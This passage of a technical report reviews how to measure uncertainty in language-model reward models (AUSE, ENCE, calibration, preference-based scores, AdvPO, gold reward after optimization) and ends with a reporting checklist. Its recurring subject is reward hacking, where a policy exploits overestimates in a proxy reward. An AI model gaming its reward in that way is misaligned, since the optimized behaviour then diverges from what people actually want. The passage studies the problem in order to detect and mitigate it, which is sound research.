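Xiang, Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation*, recommend the opposite. They study networks that estimate the distance of every pixel in a single photograph, and argue that AUSE mixes the quality of the uncertainty with the accuracy of the predictions. All 11 models they tested had a higher ρ but a worse AUSE on street scenes than on indoor scenes. For one of their own models, ρ was 0.68 on street scenes and 0.31 indoors, while AUSE was 0.235 on street scenes and 0.153 indoors.

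Much of this contradiction seems to come from the units. The errors were several times larger on street scenes, and the AUSE values don't appear to have been divided by the overall error, although the formula above requires it. Dividing each by the model's root-mean-square error gives 0.09 on street scenes and 0.32 indoors, which agrees with ρ. The same division reverses the order of the two settings for all 11 models (calculated here).

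The objection of Xiang and colleagues still partly applies after this correction, because AUSE also depends on how unequal the errors are. For the six responses used to illustrate ρ and τ, the normalized AUSE is 0.07. Raising the largest gap from 5.0 to 50 lowers it to 0.01 without changing the order of the responses (calculated here). A lower AUSE on another dataset may therefore only mean that a few errors are very large and easy to spot. However, ρ also changes with the sample, since it depends on the range of σ.

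Both measures are safest for comparing uncertainty scores on the same responses and the same gaps. Accuracy is then identical, so the objection no longer applies. This is harder with ensembles, because each has its own mean reward and so its own gaps. One solution is to measure every score against the error of the reward that the optimizer uses. If ρ is high but the normalized AUSE is poor, the score probably misses some of the largest gaps.

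### Do the intervals contain the gold reward?

Calibration measures provide the scale that ranks leave out. If errors are normal and σ is right, the interval from r − 1.96σ to r + 1.96σ should contain the gold reward for 95% of responses. A calibration error combines this check over many levels:

CE = Σ wⱼ (pⱼ − p̂ⱼ)².

Here p̂ⱼ is the share of responses whose gold reward lies below the predicted quantile at level pⱼ, and the wⱼ are weights. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues found this measure the most stable and interpretable of the four they compared.

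Correct overall coverage doesn't guarantee useful uncertainties. Suppose half of all responses have σ = 0.5 and half have σ = 2. A method that gives every response the interval r ± 3.29 reaches the required 95% coverage overall, but it covers practically 100% of the first half and 90% of the second (calculated here). Because the intervals all have the same width, a penalty based on them can't identify which responses to avoid.

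The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) addresses this by sorting responses into B bins by predicted variance:

ENCE = (1/B) Σ |MV_b − MSE_b| / MV_b,

where MV_b is the mean predicted variance in a bin and MSE_b is the mean squared error. Dividing perfectly calibrated uncertainties by four raises ENCE from 0 to 15 and leaves ρ unchanged (calculated here). The measure is lopsided, though. A bin whose variance is far too large adds at most 1 to the sum, while one whose variance is far too small can add any amount.

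Calibration can worsen even as ranking improves. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* tested ensembles that predict molecular energy, using configurations with higher energies than any in their training data. Ranking improved, as measured by AUSE, but calibration error (ENCE) rose about fourfold for ensembles trained from scratch and sevenfold for pretrained ones. Recalibrating on configurations similar to the training data did not fix this. Responses optimized against a proxy reward model also differ from its training data, so researchers should check calibration on them separately.

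Perfect calibration over all responses doesn't guarantee calibration on the responses an optimizer selects. Suppose the proxy reward r is the sum of the gold reward and an independent error, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The gold reward falls below r − 1.645 for 5% of all responses, as it should for a calibrated 95% lower bound. Among responses with r = 3, it falls below that bound for 42% (calculated here), because a high proxy reward is partly the result of a positive error.

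### The most certain half and the largest overestimates

Some papers report the error among responses with low uncertainty. Pan, Yang and colleagues keep the 50% of test samples with the lowest uncertainty, S₅₀, and compute

MAE@50 = (1/|S₅₀|) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|,

the mean absolute difference between target and prediction within that half. They also report the mean squared error and R², the share of variance explained. Their targets are ratings from three preference datasets, not gold rewards. On UltraFeedback, a set of responses with AI ratings, UARM had an MAE@50 of 0.461, compared with 0.832 for a random half of a baseline model's predictions.

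The difference can come from better predictions as well as better uncertainties. Dividing MAE@50 by the same model's error on all samples would partly separate the two. Another problem is that R²@50 depends on how much the targets vary within the selected half. On one safety dataset, conformalized quantile regression had a better R²@50 than the random half (0.88 against 0.85) but a clearly worse MAE@50 (0.31 against 0.21).

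These measures suit applications that use only trustworthy rewards, such as filtering training data. They leave out the uncertain half, which may contain most of the errors that heavy optimization finds. The UARM paper claims less reward hacking in its abstract, but its experiments test only predictions on fixed datasets, and it lists broader tests of reinforcement learning as future work.

A more relevant measure for optimization is the share of the largest overestimates that the uncertainty score flags. Let T be the 1% of responses with the largest overestimates, and F the 5% with the highest uncertainties. The share is

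|T ∩ F| / |T|.

A random uncertainty score gets 5%, and one that misses the worst responses entirely gets 0%, even if its ρ is 0.94. A perfect uncertainty score gets less than 100% because some large errors occur at moderate σ. If errors average zero and log σ is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, a perfect score gets about 52% (calculated for this report).

The values 1% and 5% are arbitrary, so studies should fix them before looking at the results. The measure also needs many responses. In a sample of 2,000, T has only 20 members, and a share near one half has a standard error of about 11 percentage points even if the members are independent.

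### What preference labels can and cannot show

All the measures above need a numerical truth, which ordinary preference data lack. *RewardUQ*, from February 2026, therefore evaluates uncertainty through comparisons. Each method gives a response an interval around its reward. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap, and as true if the preferred response has the higher reward. With w for the share of true predictions, CT for the share that are confident and true, and CF for the share that are confident and false, the ranking score is

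RS = CT / (w + α(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + αw).

*RewardUQ* uses α = 0.2 to balance accuracy and well-placed confidence. Unlike ρ, this score changes when all uncertainties shrink by the same factor, because fewer intervals then overlap.

*RewardUQ* also compares predicted preference probabilities, and their upper and lower bounds, with observed frequencies. The error for the bounds counts only bounds that are too narrow, so an extremely wide interval has zero error. The ranking score compensates for this, because such intervals produce no confident predictions.

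Preference tests don't measure the size of a gap in reward. Suppose the proxy gives two responses 5.0 and 1.0, each with an interval of ±0.5, and the gold rewards are 2.0 and 1.5. The proxy is confident that the first response is better, and it is right, but it overstates the difference by 3.5. We can't detect this from one label per pair. With many labels per pair, we could estimate the difference under the Bradley-Terry model, but only if it is small. Leads of 4 and 6 correspond to winning 98.2% and 99.8% of the time, so distinguishing them takes hundreds of labels for a single pair. Preference tests can show whether a method is confident about the wrong order, which is a serious fault, but they can't replace an experiment with known rewards.

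*RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning to keep the quality of the uncertainty estimates separate from the effects of training. That separation is sensible for developing methods, but finding out whether an uncertainty penalty helps still requires evaluating the optimized policy.

### Gold reward after optimization

The direct test is to optimize the same proxy with and without the penalty and compare the gold rewards. The result reflects factors that the other measures leave out, such as the scale of the penalty, the sign of the errors and the new responses that optimization finds.

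This measure also depends on λ and the optimizer, so it can't isolate the quality of the uncertainty score. Even with a good score, a λ that is too small changes almost nothing, and one that is too large leads to responses like C. Coste and colleagues found that the same kind of penalty prevented the decline in gold reward under best-of-n but had to be combined with a KL penalty to do so under PPO. They also chose the KL weight that gave each method the best final performance. Developers who have no gold model can't tune this way, so results at the best setting are optimistic. Choosing λ on some prompts and testing on others removes part of this advantage, and reporting the gold reward for a range of λ shows how much the result depends on that choice.

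A penalty can also help just by slowing optimization. Plotting gold reward against KL divergence shows whether the penalty does more than early stopping would. Another control is to retrain with the uncertainties shuffled among the responses to each prompt. This keeps the sizes of the penalties but removes their connection to the errors, so any advantage of the real scores comes from which responses they penalize more.

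Zhang and colleagues' work is one case where how uncertainty is used may matter as much as the score. Their method, adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), uses the last-layer confidence width described earlier but doesn't subtract it from each reward. The usual penalty assumes the worst plausible reward weights φ separately for every response, and these assumptions can contradict each other because weights that are bad for one response may be good for another. AdvPO instead uses the single set of plausible weights that is worst for the policy's responses on average. If M is the identity matrix, b is 1 and two equally likely responses have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), the separate penalties average 1, while the joint penalty is 0.71 (calculated here).

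AdvPO also subtracts the reward of reference responses, such as good answers from the training data. With g for the difference between the average embeddings of the policy's responses and the reference responses, the correction to the reward of a response with embedding e is

b · eᵀM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

The size of the correction depends on whether the response lies in the direction the policy has moved away from the references. Two responses with the same confidence width can therefore get different corrections, and one may even gain reward. The rank correlation between confidence width and gap doesn't describe this correction.

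Zhang and colleagues report that AdvPO produced better policies than standard PPO and earlier uncertainty-based methods on both the dialogue and the summary data. Their evaluations involved human judges, which avoids errors that a gold model and a proxy share. But an advantage over PPO with an ensemble penalty could come from the confidence width, the joint worst case or the reference responses. The result is therefore good evidence for the whole method but weaker evidence that the width ranks individual errors well.

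### What to report

A study that gives a rank correlation between uncertainty and the gap should also state:

- which gold and proxy models it used, whether they are related, and how it put their rewards on a common scale;
- which policy and training step the responses come from, with the number of prompts and of responses per prompt;
- ρ or τ-b over all responses and within prompts, with a confidence interval from a bootstrap over prompts and the value a perfect score would reach;
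- the normalized AUSE, next to its value for random scores;
- calibration in bins of uncertainty, separately for responses from the starting policy and from the optimized one;
- the share of the largest 1% of overestimates that fall among the most uncertain 5% of responses, with a scatter plot of gap against uncertainty;
- the gold reward after optimization for several values of λ, including zero, with the optimizer and the KL divergence reached.
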